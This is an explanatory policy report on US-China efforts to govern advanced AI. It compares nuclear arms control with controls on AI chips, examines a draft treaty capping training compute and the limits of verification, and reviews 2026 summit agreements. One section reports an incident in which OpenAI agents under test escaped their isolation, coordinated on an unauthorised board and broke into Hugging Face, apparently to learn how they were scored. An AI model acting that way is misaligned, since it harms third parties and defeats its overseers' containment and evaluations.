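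Other agreements set no limits but help each side understand what the other is doing. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have warned each other before launching long-range missiles, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Governments could give similar notice of very large AI training runs, or exchange the results of safety tests. These confidence-building measures don't require inspectors, but each side has to disclose some information. Hatz cites research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a great deal of trust because explaining it could expose secrets.

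A hotline lets leaders ask what is happening before they react. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the steps governments could take immediately. The people at both ends would need to understand AI, and companies would need to tell their governments quickly when something went wrong.

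### Enriched uranium and AI chips

Nuclear inspectors focus on nuclear material because knowledge is hard to contain. Many physicists could sketch a simple atomic bomb, but they could not build one without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Writers on AI usually propose controlling advanced chips for the same reason.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common, but enriching it to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers want is slow and difficult | The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells |
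| Detectability | Enrichment leaves radioactive particles that inspectors can pick up on a cotton swab | Chips leave no such trace, though large data centres stand out by their size and electricity use |
| Civilian use | Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, so weapons-grade material needs explaining | The same chip can train a dangerous model or answer a student's question |

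Chips compare well with enriched uranium on scarcity, since few companies can make them. AI companies also replace their chips every few years, whereas uranium enriched in the 1960s would still work in a bomb. A government that tracked new chip production would therefore soon know where most of the world's useful chips were. However, China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwan's.

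Small numbers of chips are easy to hide. A data centre with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI, would draw one or two megawatts, about as much as a large office building.

The biggest difficulty in applying nuclear-style inspections to AI is that chips also have civilian uses. An inspector who finds 10,000 chips learns very little until someone shows what they are doing, whereas finding weapons-grade uranium in a country with no civilian use for it is enough to establish a violation. The IAEA also uses a rough figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, for the amount needed to make a bomb. Nobody knows how many chips it would take to build a superintelligence, and the number falls as algorithms improve.

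Unlike uranium, a trained AI model can be copied, and once someone has copied its weights, controls on the chips that trained it come too late. According to Hatz, the main study of the comparison therefore adapts the general logic of controlling an input but drops most of the nuclear details.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably wipe out humanity. One of them, David Abecassis, had earlier criticised Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their draft, published in November 2025, would stop the development of superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, where each could veto any decision. Scher and colleagues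 estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

The draft limits the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations:

- **Above 10^24 operations**, training would be illegal. DeepSeek's V3 model used about three times that amount.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations**, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the training in writing.
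- **Below 10^22 operations**, anyone could train a model without permission.

People could keep using existing AI models, including those trained above the limit, but could train them only a little further.

To enforce the limits, members would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Owners would keep their chips and could still sell AI services.

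Inspectors would rely on the fact that chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. A data centre that connects its chips with slow cables can still run models for customers but can't train a large one. Cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared work would provide further checks.

A limit on training computation would soon be useless if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, the 16 chips that need two years to reach the limit today could, four years from now, train an equally capable model in about nine days (two years divided by 3^4). The draft therefore bans research into more capable general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips, but allows narrower work such as medical diagnosis.

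Countries that refused to join or broke the rules would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on their AI facilities. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. This gives the threat behind MAIM a legal form, because the attacker would have to publicly explain its target and what would make it stop. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first.

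Much of what is proposed for AI has a precedent in arms control. The draft notes that American and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years checking factories that had once made intermediate-range missiles, and that the naval treaty of 1922 named individual warships for scrapping. It sensibly warns that such examples show that a measure is politically possible, but not that it would work for AI.

### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

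The obvious weakness of the scheme is that chips can be hidden. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and say finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. By their figures, 1,000 hidden H100s would cost about $31 million and could reach the legal limit in 12 days, while 100 would take about four months.

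Reaching the limit would not produce a superintelligence, since many models had passed it before the draft appeared. The draft sets the limit low to leave a margin for cheating, and a training run 100 times larger would take the 1,000 chips more than three years. Secret research on algorithms would shrink that margin. A small secret cluster is dangerous only when combined with such research, so the ban on research is as important as the count of chips.

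It is also harder to check. The leading AI companies employed roughly 5,000 researchers in 2025, few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they worked. The draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But it admits that a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a different kind of AI, and cameras in data centres would not detect them.

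Either superpower could also block an inspection of itself. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council must approve each one unanimously. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A Chinese or American veto would look suspicious, and the other government could respond with sabotage if it had credible evidence of cheating, but it would have to rely on its own intelligence, as it would without a treaty.

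The draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, because no army will let foreigners examine everything it does. But a government would be most likely to hide a secret project at these sites.

The scheme may already be out of date. As set out in August 2025, it assumed that existing models could not do much to build their successors, so it concentrated on training and let companies keep running the models they had. It acknowledged that this would have to change once AI could automate much of its own development. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, inspectors would have to check what chips were being used for even when they weren't training a model, which is much harder to do without reading private data.

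Some specialists are more hopeful. A study of nuclear verification covered in Hatz's survey concludes that governments might reduce the difficulties to a level arms controllers have handled before if they focus on hardware and develop their methods in advance. That is plausible for very large training runs, but it would not be enough if, as the draft argues, a single successful cheat could be fatal.

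### Where the comparison fails

Limits on warheads did almost no harm to the civilian economy, because warheads had no civilian use. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a limit on training would also hold back tools for hospitals, schools and offices. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean losing some of these benefits and would hurt industry and financial markets.

American and Soviet negotiators discussed weapons that their governments owned, but private companies own most advanced AI and might know more about it than the officials negotiating over it. This difference is manageable. American regulators already station two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and Congress passed a law requiring private firms to comply with the ban on chemical weapons.

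Copying is a more serious problem. When one superpower cut up a bomber, the other could confirm from photographs that it was gone, but a company that deletes a model can't prove that no copy survives. An AI treaty therefore has to prevent dangerous models from being built, and the draft would not recall the 50 to 100 models that were already over its limit in 2025.

The last difference is that a superintelligence could harm the country that built it even if that country had no enemies, whereas a warhead in a silo threatens its owner mainly by provoking an enemy or through an accident. According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM paper who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are.

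Fear of catastrophe would discourage some violations even if inspections were imperfect, as in RAND's model of secret cheating. How good a treaty's verification must be therefore depends on how far the two governments agree about the danger. Nuclear rivals did not have to agree on much, because each could see what the other's bombs would do to its cities.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the September agreement

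In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The test was meant to isolate the agents, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

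The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that they were probably its own. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Beijing could have spent that week believing that the American government was responsible.

By September the two governments were preparing to discuss such dangers. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to talking about "shared risks" at a meeting with Chinese officials that weekend. RAND researchers had called for careful diplomacy of this kind a year earlier.

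*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts that each government published after Xi's visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The main difference between the accounts is that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council called them an "AI" dialogue.

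In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between their political systems. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

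### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

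A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision would cover far more than one limited to starting major operations. Some warships can already shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor's approval, because a person would be too slow. That could break the broader rule but would be compatible with the narrower one. Even the narrower rule leaves open what involvement means. An officer might approve each target, or might switch on a fleet of drones and let them choose. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

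Trump spoke in more general terms, saying that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). In September his defence secretary had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

None of the written statements from the talks contains the agreement on human control, although the leaders put other promises in writing that day. After a separate meeting, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence the United States and the Soviet Union had endorsed in 1985. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists the declaration's four main points, and AI is not among them. The omission proves little about what Trump and Xi said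 in private, since Russia was also a party to the declaration. But if officials later disagree about the promise on military AI, they will have no shared text to consult.

### Two earlier agreements

The American and Soviet governments agreed in June 1963 to set up their hotline. They specified the equipment, the cable route, a backup radio link and the languages, and promised to get messages to their leaders quickly. They chose teleprinters over telephones so that each leader would have a written text and time to think about it. The line carried urgent messages during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

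The published sentences on the AI channel contain none of this detail, such as named offices or a definition of an incident. The governments will have to decide whether Washington should tell Beijing about every escaped agent or only about one that reaches a Chinese network. Washington would need to report enough that Beijing isn't left unsure what happened, but not so much that it reveals weaknesses in American AI. It can also only pass on what companies have found out and told it, as the week after the Hugging Face attack showed.

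A communication channel is also useful only if both sides answer it. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, American diplomats waited hours for Chinese officials to return their calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese leaders have tended to see crisis hotlines as a convenience for Americans who operate near China's coast. An AI incident might be different, because either country could need to explain itself to the other.

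The closest precedent for the promise on military AI dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, which made the 2024 statement firmer in form than the Shenzhen understanding, though much narrower. It was also easy to accept, because neither country wanted to let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. Many officers do want AI to choose targets or direct drones, so they would have to give up more under a broader promise. No inspector can check either promise from outside, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a program decided to launch it.

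Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. If governments don't do this, he thinks fatal mistakes will recur until one is catastrophic. A person who approves everything a program suggests would technically satisfy both promises.

### What the two governments have accepted

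The talks had produced the following results by early December 2026.

| Subject | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Agreed | Written statements by both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed, with no details published | Written statements by both governments |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Expected by Washington | Bessent's speech |
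| Human involvement in military decisions | Reported | Bessent's interview |
| Joint guardrails or moderate regulation | Reported | Trump's remarks |
| Limits on the pace or scale of AI development | Not accepted by either government | No commitment in the announced dialogue |
| Foreign inspection of data centres | Not accepted by either government | No provision in the announced dialogue |

The items that both governments have confirmed in writing are the ones that require the smallest concessions. Arms control has often started this way, and Scher and colleagues also want to begin with transparency and build up to a full treaty. In 1963 the superpowers agreed to set up a hotline and within two months signed a ban on most nuclear tests. They exempted underground tests because they could not agree on how to detect them. An early AI treaty might likewise cover only the largest data centres.

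Both governments have reasons to refuse even that. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from American policy that a larger lead is always better, and on that view no lead would be large enough to trade for a treaty.

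China's record on nuclear weapons suggests how it might respond to limits on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Beijing has always rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Salib likewise expects China to reject any pacing agreement that keeps it behind. An equal ceiling for both countries, as in the draft treaty, would avoid this objection, but the United States would give up more because American companies would have to cut back further to meet it.

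The draft would also let members buy AI chips from each other under supervision. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, closing one of the gaps that Anthropic had complained about. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write the rule, although he is also Washington's lead official on relations with China and had worked with Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the AI dialogue. Access to chips is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer Beijing in return for limits, but there is no sign that it intends to offer it.

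At the start of December, Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time in a year, and there was no sign of a new agreement on AI. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was not trying to strangle China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Military officials from the two countries had met twice in November, once on crisis communications and once on dangerous encounters at sea. They were also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but disagreements within the American administration had slowed it.
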